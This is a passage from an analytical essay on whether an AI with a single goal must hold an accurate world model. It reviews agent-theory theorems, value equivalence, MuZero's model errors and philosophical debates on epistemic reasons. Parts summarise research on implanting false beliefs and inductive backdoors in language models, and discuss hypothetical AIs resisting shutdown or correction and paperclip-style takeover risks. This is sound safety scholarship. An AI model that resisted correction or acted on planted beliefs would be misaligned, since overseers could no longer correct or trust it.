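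This theorem comes closest to the situation in the convergence argument, because the agent has a single utility throughout. But it guarantees a model only of the features that affect that utility. The forecaster must understand what makes a road freeze but need not know whether ice causes accidents. In the dam example, the number of people downstream doesn't affect the builder's utility, so a builder with no regret under any change could still know nothing about them.

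Even the upstream part makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every feature of its environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can cope with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. A forecaster who always works on the same road, in stable conditions, might do well just by reading the thermometer.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any feature that influences its utility. This suits forecasting and classification, but not a robot that alters its surroundings. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as an industrial robot that uses tools and transforms products.

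### Many goals in a fixed environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. A world model here is a list of approximations to these transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

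A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

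Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who sees which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or masters deeper goals. For a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| Transition probability | Largest error | Error relative to the probability |
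|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 471% |

For something that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound permits an error nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the bound even if it treats the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions. But depth can make up for a lack of skill, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 is subject to the same limits if it can handle goals of depth 901.

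The proof again depends on finding where the agent switches. Suppose the agent must try a certain action in a certain state 50 times, returning to that state after each attempt. This makes a goal of depth 101. The agent's first action commits it to one of two conditions for success: a particular outcome must follow at most *k* of the attempts, or it must follow more than *k*. As *k* increases, the better choice changes from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". An agent that always makes the better choice switches at the median number of times the outcome would occur. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, the agent switches at 15, and dividing by 50 gives 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

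The one-in-a-thousand outcome has a 95 per cent chance of producing no successes in 50 attempts, so the agent should choose "at most *k*" even when *k* is 0. It should do the same for any probability below about 1.4 per cent, so these particular goals can't be used to tell such probabilities apart.

In some environments, other goals can force more accuracy about rare events than the formula guarantees, but only on agents that make good choices between options that are very unlikely to succeed. If the environment also contained a fair coin, a goal could offer the agent a choice between getting the rare outcome in a single attempt and throwing twelve heads in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 4,096. An agent that thought the rare outcome impossible would choose the coin, and its chance of success would be only about a quarter of the best achievable. That would break the limit of 0.1 on its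 failure rate, even though both options nearly always fail.

For each transition, the proof needs only a small family of goals, but those goals are about that transition. The agent reveals how often an outcome follows an action because someone has given it the goal of making that outcome happen a certain number of times. An agent that never has such goals may not need to know how often the outcome follows the action.

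Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such world model if it is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next step, even if it is perfect at those. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. If the right button does worse, the left button is the better choice whether it opens a door nine times in ten or three times in ten. No procedure can establish more about a transition probability from such an agent's choices than that it lies between 0 and 1.

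They also tested their method on agents that don't satisfy the theorem's premise. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on records of random behaviour, with longer records producing more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the recovered world model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the formula.

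Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. They also describe a variant in which the agent's choices must fit its own beliefs but need not succeed. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, even if they are false. The recovered model in the original theorem is therefore accurate only because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds.

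Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two features change in the same step because one causes the other. An agent can achieve any goal in a fixed environment by knowing how often each combination of their values occurs. It needs to know which feature is the cause only if somebody may intervene on one of them.

### Random behaviour, hidden states and memory

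Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that may act at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options gets at least half the success of the better one without revealing which is better.

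The guarantee for such agents is also weaker. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of about 0.12 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.001, it allows an error of about 0.0365, which is more than 36 times the probability.

The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states. To achieve the goals in the proof, such an agent can do no better than commit to one option with its first action and then move at random. It needs to know which option is more likely to succeed under random movement, and it may succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.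 A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random takes a long time.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals at which the agent must succeed. In the original proof, a goal such as "exactly 15 successes in 50 attempts" can be met by more than two trillion sequences, because the successes and failures can come in any order. Cifuentes uses goals that can be met by only two sequences, such as three successes in a row or eight failures in a row, and finds the lengths at which the agent's preference between them changes. For agents that don't act at random, the error then shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than 1/√*n*. The smaller range of goals makes the premise more realistic, although each goal is still about the transition it is used to reveal.

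In all these theorems, the agent either works in a single environment or knows how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical entrance halls, but the way out is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have something different in its memory in one hall than in the other. How different its memory must be depends on how often it reaches the hall, how much worse it does after a wrong turn, and how close to optimal it is.

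The theorem does not require the agent to remember which building it is in if the differences between the buildings never change which actions are best for its goals. Yamin and colleagues can recover how each environment works from the agent's memory only by adding goals that test the results of single actions, and by assuming that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do at those goals. Without the added goals, they prove only that the memory must keep the distinctions that change what the agent should do, which is selective accuracy.

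### Models that are wrong where it makes no difference

Some designers of AI agents use this kind of selectivity deliberately. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model suited to the planning it will do, instead of trying to predict everything.

Some agents plan by estimating the value of each state, meaning how much reward they can expect from then on. To evaluate an action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might follow, usually giving less weight to the future. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value estimates.

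Suppose a factory's steel order arrives in full half the time and otherwise not at all. A full delivery is worth 10 to the agent, half a delivery is worth 5, and no delivery is worth 0, so placing the order is worth 5 on average. The order is also worth 5 under a model in which half the steel always arrives. That model is wrong about every delivery, but it leads to the same decision about whether to place the order.

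The error shows up when the order is valued for a second purpose. Suppose that keeping a furnace lit is worth 8 and takes at least half a delivery. For this purpose the order is worth 4 on average, but the false model gives 8. Only the true probabilities of the three outcomes give both an average of 5 for the first purpose and 4 for the second.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and value estimates grow, fewer models agree with the environment on all of them, until only the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states, five actions and known rewards, a model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If at least one policy tries each action in each state, then with ten independent sets of value estimates the model can still vary in at most 1,000 dimensions, and with 20 it cannot vary at all.

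The value estimates in that result can be any numbers, and an agent with one goal has no use for most of them. A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give the right value, under the agent's actual reward, for each policy in a chosen set. Many false models can meet this requirement even when the set includes every possible policy, and in that case a policy that is best according to any of them is also best in reality. The model can give any behaviour to a feature that doesn't affect how well any of the chosen policies does, such as the background of an image.

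An agent with one fixed reward can do as well as possible with a model that is badly wrong about much of its environment. This is compatible with the theorem on many goals, because Richens and colleagues consider an agent that has to succeed at goals about every transition, which leaves little room for error in its model.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, learns a model of roughly this kind. The model turns the current state into a set of numbers and uses them to predict rewards, the value of later positions and the moves that the program's search will favour. It does not predict the next board or screen. The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues shows that, under mild assumptions, this training reduces an upper limit on the model's errors about value.

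In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate MuZero's learned models are. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

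When an agent followed its own policy, its model was almost perfect over short sequences. The errors grew with sequence length, up to the tested maximum of ten steps in the control tasks and five in Breakout. Jinke He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

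To see how much these errors matter, He and colleagues had the agents plan by searching through possible futures. MuZero's learned policy normally guides this search towards actions the agent already favours. Without that guidance, search with the learned model worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than search with the true rules, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. With guidance, planning improved on the learned policy to a limited extent in both control tasks and not at all in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the guidance also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

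So MuZero's models fall short even of value equivalence. Their errors concern reward and limit the agent's own performance, so they are harmful blind spots, whereas a false picture of the background would be a harmless one. The errors probably arise because the agent learns from its own play and gets little evidence about actions it rarely tries. The experiments do not directly test the convergence argument, because MuZero does not consider whether better information would be worth getting. They do show that an agent can become good at a fixed task with a model that is reliable only close to its usual behaviour. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to systems with additional training objectives.

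### How far instrumental goals close the gap

Each goal an agent must achieve, and each environment it must succeed in, rules out some errors in its world model. An assistant that takes instructions from millions of people has to succeed at many goals, roughly as the theorem on many goals assumes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that such an agent should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical processes and the consequences of actions, but that its world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The convergence argument, however, concerns an agent with a single final goal and doesn't require it to be good at goals it doesn't have.

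One reply is that an agent with one final goal will have many instrumental goals. An AI that wants only to make paperclips needs steel, electricity, machinery and a factory that stays open. Securing each of these takes many steps, and the AI has to plan for metal prices, the power grid and employment law. The argument shows that an ambitious agent may need a much broader world model than its final goal would suggest. The furnace in the steel example could be one of these instrumental goals, and adding it was enough to expose the false model.

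But the theorem on many goals covers an agent that succeeds at any goal somebody gives it, including pointless ones such as making an outcome happen more than 15 times in 50. An agent with one final goal picks its own instrumental goals, and it can pick those it already knows how to achieve. If a paperclip maker understands the steel market but not the aluminium market, it may make its paperclips from steel. It can do fairly well without ever learning whether aluminium would have been cheaper.

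A paperclip maker also needs to achieve its instrumental goals only as well as its final goal requires. Suppose one supplier delivers on time 95 per cent of the time and its only rival 60 per cent. An agent that estimates the first figure at 80 per cent will still choose the more reliable supplier. But if its goal were to bet correctly on whether more than 44 of that supplier's next 50 deliveries will be on time, the same error would lead it to bet that they won't be, and it would lose about 96 per cent of the time. The theorem on many goals derives the world model's accuracy from the agent's success at bets like this, which a paperclip maker has little reason to make.

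Instrumental goals matter only because they serve the final goal. If the colour of the lorry that delivers the steel doesn't affect paperclip production, directly or indirectly, then it makes no difference to any instrumental goal the agent adopts for the sake of paperclips. The agent can ignore plans that depend on the colour, because doing so never means fewer paperclips. Its model can therefore be wrong about the colour, however many instrumental goals it has.

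How much this leaves out depends on the agent's plans. In a closely connected economy, all but a few facts have some influence on a very large project. But the formula for rational inattention implies that a fact with only a faint influence is worth only a small effort to learn.

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the convergence argument better because it requires only one goal. An agent that expects its environment to change in many ways has a reason to learn how the features that influence its goal affect one another. Its model would be incomplete about changes it considered too unlikely or too harmless to prepare for, and the theorem would still guarantee nothing about how well it models features that do not influence its goal.

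All of these theorems assume that an agent succeeds and deduce from this that it has a world model, so they do not predict that an agent will become competent. A seriously harmful blind spot would cause high regret in some of the situations they cover, so an agent with one does not satisfy their premises. Anyone who uses them to argue that an advanced AI will have a broadly accurate world model must first show that it will succeed at a wide range of goals or in a wide range of environments. Wanting to do well at a single goal does not establish this. If an AI has this wide competence for some other reason, such as broad training, its accuracy is evidence about that training and not about the convergence argument.

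## Why an agent might know more than its present goals require

An agent's goals limit what it has a reason to learn, but it may still know more than they require. It may keep knowledge for decisions it cannot yet foresee, or correct a trivial error because the error conflicts with an important belief. It may have learned about the world before it had any goals. Some definitions of superintelligence are also so broad that anything meeting them would have to be good at nearly every subject.

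### Keeping knowledge in case

Suppose an AI that runs a steelworks has retired an old furnace and must decide whether to keep the repair manual. Keeping it costs 1 a year, but it would save 50 in any year the furnace had to return to service. The manual has option value, meaning it is worth something now because it might be useful later. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 2 per cent a year.

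If the true chance is 5 per cent, the manual saves 2.5 a year on average and costs 1. An AI that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent values the manual at only 0.05, so it discards the manual and loses an average of 1.5 a year. The AI followed the right rule, but the probability in its world model was wrong, which left it with a harmful blind spot.

An AI that was certain of its chance of needing the manual would have no reason to check the figure, but a little doubt would give it one. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the correct figure is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. Its overall chance of needing the manual is then 0.59 per cent, still too low to justify keeping it. But finding out which figure is correct is worth 0.15, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI would then keep the manual and gain 1.5.

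Experience can also correct a doubtful agent. If the furnace has to return to service in the first year, the AI should raise its credence in the 5 per cent figure from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent, enough to make it keep such manuals in future. But some losses are much harder to notice. If the manual also described a cheaper way to make steel, the AI would overpay every year without seeing anything unusual.

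An agent can discard information it later needs without having made a mistake. If an AI discards 1,000 manuals, each with a true 0.1 per cent chance of being needed within the year, it has a 63 per cent chance of needing at least one. Discarding them was still right, because keeping them all would have used 1,000 units of resources to save an average of 50.

Option value is greatest for knowledge that the agent could not get back in time. If the AI could buy another copy of the manual for 3 whenever the furnace returned, discarding it would cost only 0.15 a year on average, so the AI should discard it even if it knows that the true chance is 5 per cent. Sharing can make knowledge more worth keeping. If 100 steelworks share one copy and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of needing it, the copy saves an average of 5 a year and is worth keeping. A large group of cooperating AIs may therefore have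 reason to keep much more knowledge than any of them would keep alone.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to an agent's final goals. If part of its utility function takes a lot of memory or computation and is unlikely ever to affect a choice, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. Omohundro mentions the same possibility but thinks it would probably be rare. By this reasoning, an agent that misjudged which situations it would face could delete a part of its utility function that it would later have wanted to act on.

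Judging which facts are relevant takes effort, as does learning them. An agent might therefore make a habit of seeking the truth if this serves its goals better on average than deciding case by case what to learn.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

The steelworks AI knows that the furnace might return, but an agent can also face a possibility it has never conceived of. Economists call not having conceived of a possibility "unawareness". Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to consider all its possible vulnerabilities, but it can consider only the ones it can think of.

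An agent can suspect that it has overlooked some possibilities. It might look at how often events have surprised it before and set aside some probability for "something else". But it still wouldn't know what to learn. Suppose it reserves 5 per cent for an unforeseen problem. Exactly one of 10,000 manuals would solve the problem, saving 50 units of resources, but the agent has no idea which. Each manual then has a 0.0005 per cent chance of being needed, so it is worth keeping only if that uses less than 0.00025 units. A general ability to solve half of such problems as they arose would be worth 1.25 units.

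So unawareness gives an agent a stronger reason to keep spare capacity, such as free memory, money and the ability to learn quickly, than to study any particular subject. Very cheap storage weakens this conclusion, because the AI could save all 10,000 manuals. But a saved manual does not improve the AI's predictions until the AI reads it, and the AI has to recognise that it has a problem before it can pick the right one in time.

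Economists have also studied how an agent should revise its beliefs when it discovers a new possibility. One proposal is that it should reduce the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion. If it thought a strike was twice as likely as a flood, it should still think so after learning that cyberattacks are possible. This rule helps the agent after the discovery, but doesn't help it anticipate what it will discover.

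### Whether one error exposes another

Facts are connected, so an error about a fact that is unimportant to an agent's goals may lead to errors about important ones. The agent would then have a reason to correct the original error, and might also notice that it contradicts the agent's other beliefs.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, imagines training a system that has learned the general structure of arithmetic from many problems to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve this for a limited range of problems, but he thinks the exception would very probably break down on new problems far outside that range. He meant this as an analogy for how hard it is to make an AI corrigible, or willing to let people correct it or shut it down, when its general reasoning favours resisting them.

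The example works as a claim about beliefs because the facts of arithmetic are tightly connected. Subtracting 222 from both sides of 222 + 222 = 555 gives 222 = 333. Subtracting it again gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1, which makes all numbers equal. An agent that reasons normally must give up either the false sum or the rest of arithmetic. It will also keep meeting the same sum in other forms, such as 4 × 111 or the total of two bills for 222.

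The agent could also say "555" when somebody asks that exact question and use 444 for everything else. It would then give a false answer without having a false belief. Somebody who tested it only by asking that question might think they had changed its world model when they had only changed its answer.

Most subjects are less tightly connected than arithmetic. In his 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might know at once that this was false, because the pebble was the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough. Yudkowsky also notes that a penny on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but nobody could tell from looking at the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. He concludes that some connections are much stronger than others and some lies are never discovered, though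 he thinks people usually underestimate how many traces a lie leaves.

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky suggested that the laws of physics could be worked out from a single pebble. One reader objected that electromagnetic and nuclear forces hold a pebble together, so an almost identical one might exist in a universe where gravity worked quite differently. A fact can therefore belong to a well-connected subject and still leave very little trace in the particular thing an agent is looking at.

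Experiments on language models provide some evidence about which errors get exposed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, they trained it on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

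Many of the errors spread to related tasks. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Whether the model could detect an error depended largely on how plausible the error was. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. When a falsehood was more plausible, such as an invented decision by a golfer in 2022, the model usually kept affirming it. This happened even when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, more reasoning made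 little difference.

Slocum and colleagues also searched a smaller Llama model for a pattern of internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most of the falsehoods but failed for the most plausible ones. This suggests that a model may have no simple internal sign that a plausible implanted belief is unusual.

These results make it hard to argue that connections between facts will generally correct errors, because an error can spread without being exposed. But ordinary errors are probably less durable than the ones tested. For each false fact, the researchers wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and explanations of its consequences. An ordinary mistake has no such support, so it is more likely to conflict with related facts.

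An agent is most likely to correct an error when it already knows a lot about closely related facts and has occasion to compare them. Almost any agent that builds things meets this condition for arithmetic and basic physics, but not for largely isolated facts, such as who attended a particular meeting 30 years ago. The connections between facts are therefore a good reason to expect accuracy about general principles, but a much weaker reason to expect it about particulars.

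### What models learn before they have goals

Today's language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. The model has to predict whatever comes next, whether the text is about steel, court gossip or the colour of a lorry. Developers don't instruct it to ignore subjects that will be useless for a later goal.

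In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. When a system makes a wrong prediction, training can detect and correct the error, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. This describes pretraining well, because the text provides an answer to every prediction. It is less true of an agent that gathers its own evidence, which can only learn from the predictions it makes and then checks.

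Pretraining gives models an early grasp of human concepts. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current AIs need to understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development. It adds that a system can know what these ideas mean without being motivated by them. So a model might understand many things that are irrelevant to its eventual goals.

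Pretraining may be the best practical reason to expect broad knowledge in advanced AI. This reason is independent of the convergence argument, because a model would learn much the same facts without being given a goal. The text it learns from also includes people's mistakes and omits whatever nobody has written down.

### Whether later training keeps that knowledge

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions or do particular kinds of work. This can damage the model's knowledge in unexpected ways. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained finished models on invented documents to give them unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves. They then asked the models about people, companies and substances unrelated to those documents.

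The researchers measured how likely a model was to call each thing real, then subtracted the average for made-up things from the average for real ones. For Qwen3-14B, this gap fell from 87 percentage points to 31. Its probability of calling Harry Potter real rose from 1 per cent to 55, and for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 per cent to 53. The model's average score on tests of reasoning, following instructions and using tools fell only from about 81 to 75.

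So a model can lose an important part of its world model and remain generally competent. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar in versions of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Training on a single false fact made no clear difference to scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, but it destroyed much of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

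The damage depends on the training method. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, but put the relevant fact in a labelled space before each document and mixed in ordinary questions and some true facts. That model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues found that a special marker before each invented document removed most of the damage, although it weakened the behaviour they were trying to produce. A label may help because the model can learn that the strange claims apply to the labelled documents and not to the world in general.

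Nutter and colleagues had more success with a method they call grafting. They trained the pretrained version of the model on the invented documents, then added the resulting changes to the finished model. This left a gap of 70 points instead of 31. The comparison suggests that much of the damage comes from disturbing what the model learned after pretraining, not just from exposing it to falsehoods.

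Even training on harmless-looking material can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) describes a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then behaved as though it were living in the 19th century, for example by mentioning the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training may have taught it to play the part of a 19th-century writer, in which case it still had its modern knowledge but no longer used it in its answers.

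All of these experiments used false or outdated material, and most did so to change what a model believed. They show that later training can damage a model's broad knowledge, but not that ordinary training usually destroys it. A developer who trains a model on accurate examples of useful work has no obvious reason to expect it to acquire false beliefs.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, may be a greater threat to obscure knowledge. The smaller model has less room for knowledge, and it learns only from the questions its developers choose. If none of those questions involves Roman concrete, nothing in this training requires the smaller model to keep the larger one's knowledge of it.

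If an AI could modify itself, its goals would determine what knowledge it kept. Deleting a single fact would save little computation, because a neural network usually spreads its knowledge across many shared parameters, but shrinking the whole network would reduce the computation needed every time it ran. An AI that ran a million copies of itself might distil most of them into specialists and keep a few with its original broad knowledge for emergencies. Under the convergence argument, it would have reason both to preserve the broad copies and to reduce what most of its copies know.

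### Superintelligence by definition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine that was hopeless at biology or history would hardly qualify, so it may seem that a superintelligence must have an accurate world model by definition.

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk uses two different ideas of intelligence. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but at a higher level. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. If "intelligence" means something different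 in each premise, the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity does not follow.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read in these different ways, so they try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If intelligence is general, they see no reason an AI could not reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. If it is only instrumental, they doubt the AI would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. A chess program can play far better than any human while knowing nothing outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would first have to realise that events off the board, such as being switched off, affect its chances of winning.

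Müller and Cannon compare a soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep deciding which problem matters and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, an AI able to widen its view in this way would be more like the general. It seems arbitrary to them that such an AI could realise that killing everyone would help it win at Go, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

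Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to agree. It could also consider whether killing everyone is bad, and if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad.

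He makes a similar point about changing goals. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and would usually keep the old one. In unusual circumstances, it might switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy all the first AI's paperclips unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

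Häggström accepts that his reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true, but does not rule it out.

His reply is convincing about goals but incomplete about knowledge. He treats all intelligence as instrumental because, he says, it is hard to think of any aspect of it that would not serve "one goal or another". The convergence argument depends on a stronger claim, that each ability serves the particular agent's goal. Knowledge of medieval music serves a historian's goals, but this gives a paperclip maker no reason to acquire it.

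Being able to investigate a question is also different from having investigated it. A superintelligent Go player might be able to work out in seconds how many people live downstream of a dam, but never do so because the answer would not help it win. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive performance, which could mean how well the AI would do if it turned its attention to a subject. If so, we could infer from the definition what a superintelligent AI could find out, but very little about what it currently believes.

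Müller and Cannon also quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition includes the broad competence that the theorems on general agents assume, but having a single goal does not guarantee that competence.

An AI also does not have to meet such a broad definition to be dangerous. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom allowed that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, and Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage. An AI that greatly outperformed people at engineering, hacking and persuasion could cause such damage while holding crude or mistaken beliefs about many other things.

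## Whether beliefs aim at truth for its own sake

The reasons for accuracy considered so far come from an agent's goals or its training. Some philosophers think there is another kind, which applies to anyone who has beliefs. If you see clear evidence that it is raining, it seems you should believe it is raining, whatever you want. If every believer should follow the evidence in this way, an agent could have reasons to be right even about facts that don't affect its decisions.

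### True belief as a means to any end

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps us achieve our goals. In *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013) cite W. V. Quine, who seems to support this view and called the study of how we ought to form beliefs "a branch of engineering". An engineer can tell you how to build a bridge but not whether to want one. Similarly, Quine's advice helps people who want the truth but gives nobody else a reason to seek it.

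Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, argues that anyone who cares about anything has a practical reason to want a mind that reliably finds the truth. He was answering Stephen Stich, who had proposed judging ways of thinking by how well they bring about whatever the thinker values, such as health or happiness, without giving truth a special place. Kornblith imagines somebody with a mind designed for happiness choosing between two toasters. They must predict the consequences of buying each one, work out how much they value those consequences and do some arithmetic. At each step, they will believe whatever is most pleasant, so they will not find out which toaster would make them happier.

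This is a good argument against a mind full of pleasant falsehoods, but Kornblith assumes that a mind suited to producing happiness would have mostly false beliefs. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, sees no reason for a follower of Stich to accept this. People need true beliefs about approaching cars and steep drops, and about toasters when buying one. They might still do better with flattering beliefs about themselves, or with the political and religious opinions their leaders approve of. McGrath thinks it is an open question whether people could form beliefs reliably where accuracy matters and unreliably elsewhere. If they can't, a general habit of seeking the truth may be their best policy.

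Mixing knowledge with ignorance is much easier than mixing true beliefs with false ones, because a person can reason flawlessly about toasters without ever thinking about the moons of Jupiter.

Sharadin points out that epistemic instrumentalists and Bostrom both rely on the idea that certain things promote almost any goal. He also finds it in Kant's argument that we have reason to help one another, since any creature with limited powers will sometimes need help, and in John Rawls's "primary goods", which people want whatever their plans in life. These philosophers drew welcome conclusions from the idea, but Bostrom's was alarming.

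Kornblith's argument has the same form as the instrumental convergence argument, so it also supports only selective accuracy. Somebody buying a toaster needs to be right about prices and heating elements, but not about the population of Peru in 1850.

### Kelly's objection

In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued against epistemic instrumentalism by pointing to truths that serve no goal. His argument can be set out in four steps.

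1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if believing the truth about it would serve one of their goals.
2. On some matters, believing the truth would serve none of a person's goals. Kelly's examples from his own life include whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed and whether Hubert Humphrey, a former US vice-president, was an only child.
3. If Kelly happens to come across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong epistemic reason to believe it.
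4. So instrumentalism is false.

In support of the third step, Kelly says that his reason for the belief would be no weaker than if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know. He also says that he would rather not know how a film ends before he has seen it, but that if he gets good evidence of the ending, he has good reason to believe the film ends that way.

An instrumentalist might reject the second step by arguing that beliefs aim at truth, so anyone with a belief about Russell has the goal of being right about him. Selim Berker's handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) gives Kelly's answer. The aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it does not follow that Kelly, who has a heart, has the goal of having one that pumps blood. Likewise, a belief may have an aim that the believer does not share.

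Kelly's conclusion is about what people have reason to believe, which is different from what they will believe. If he is right, an agent that ignores excellent evidence about Russell because the matter is useless to it is making a mistake by a standard that does not depend on its goals. But the mistake does not set back those goals, so an agent that responds only to its goals has no motive to correct it. Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that such an agent will be accurate about useless matters.

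### How instrumentalists answer

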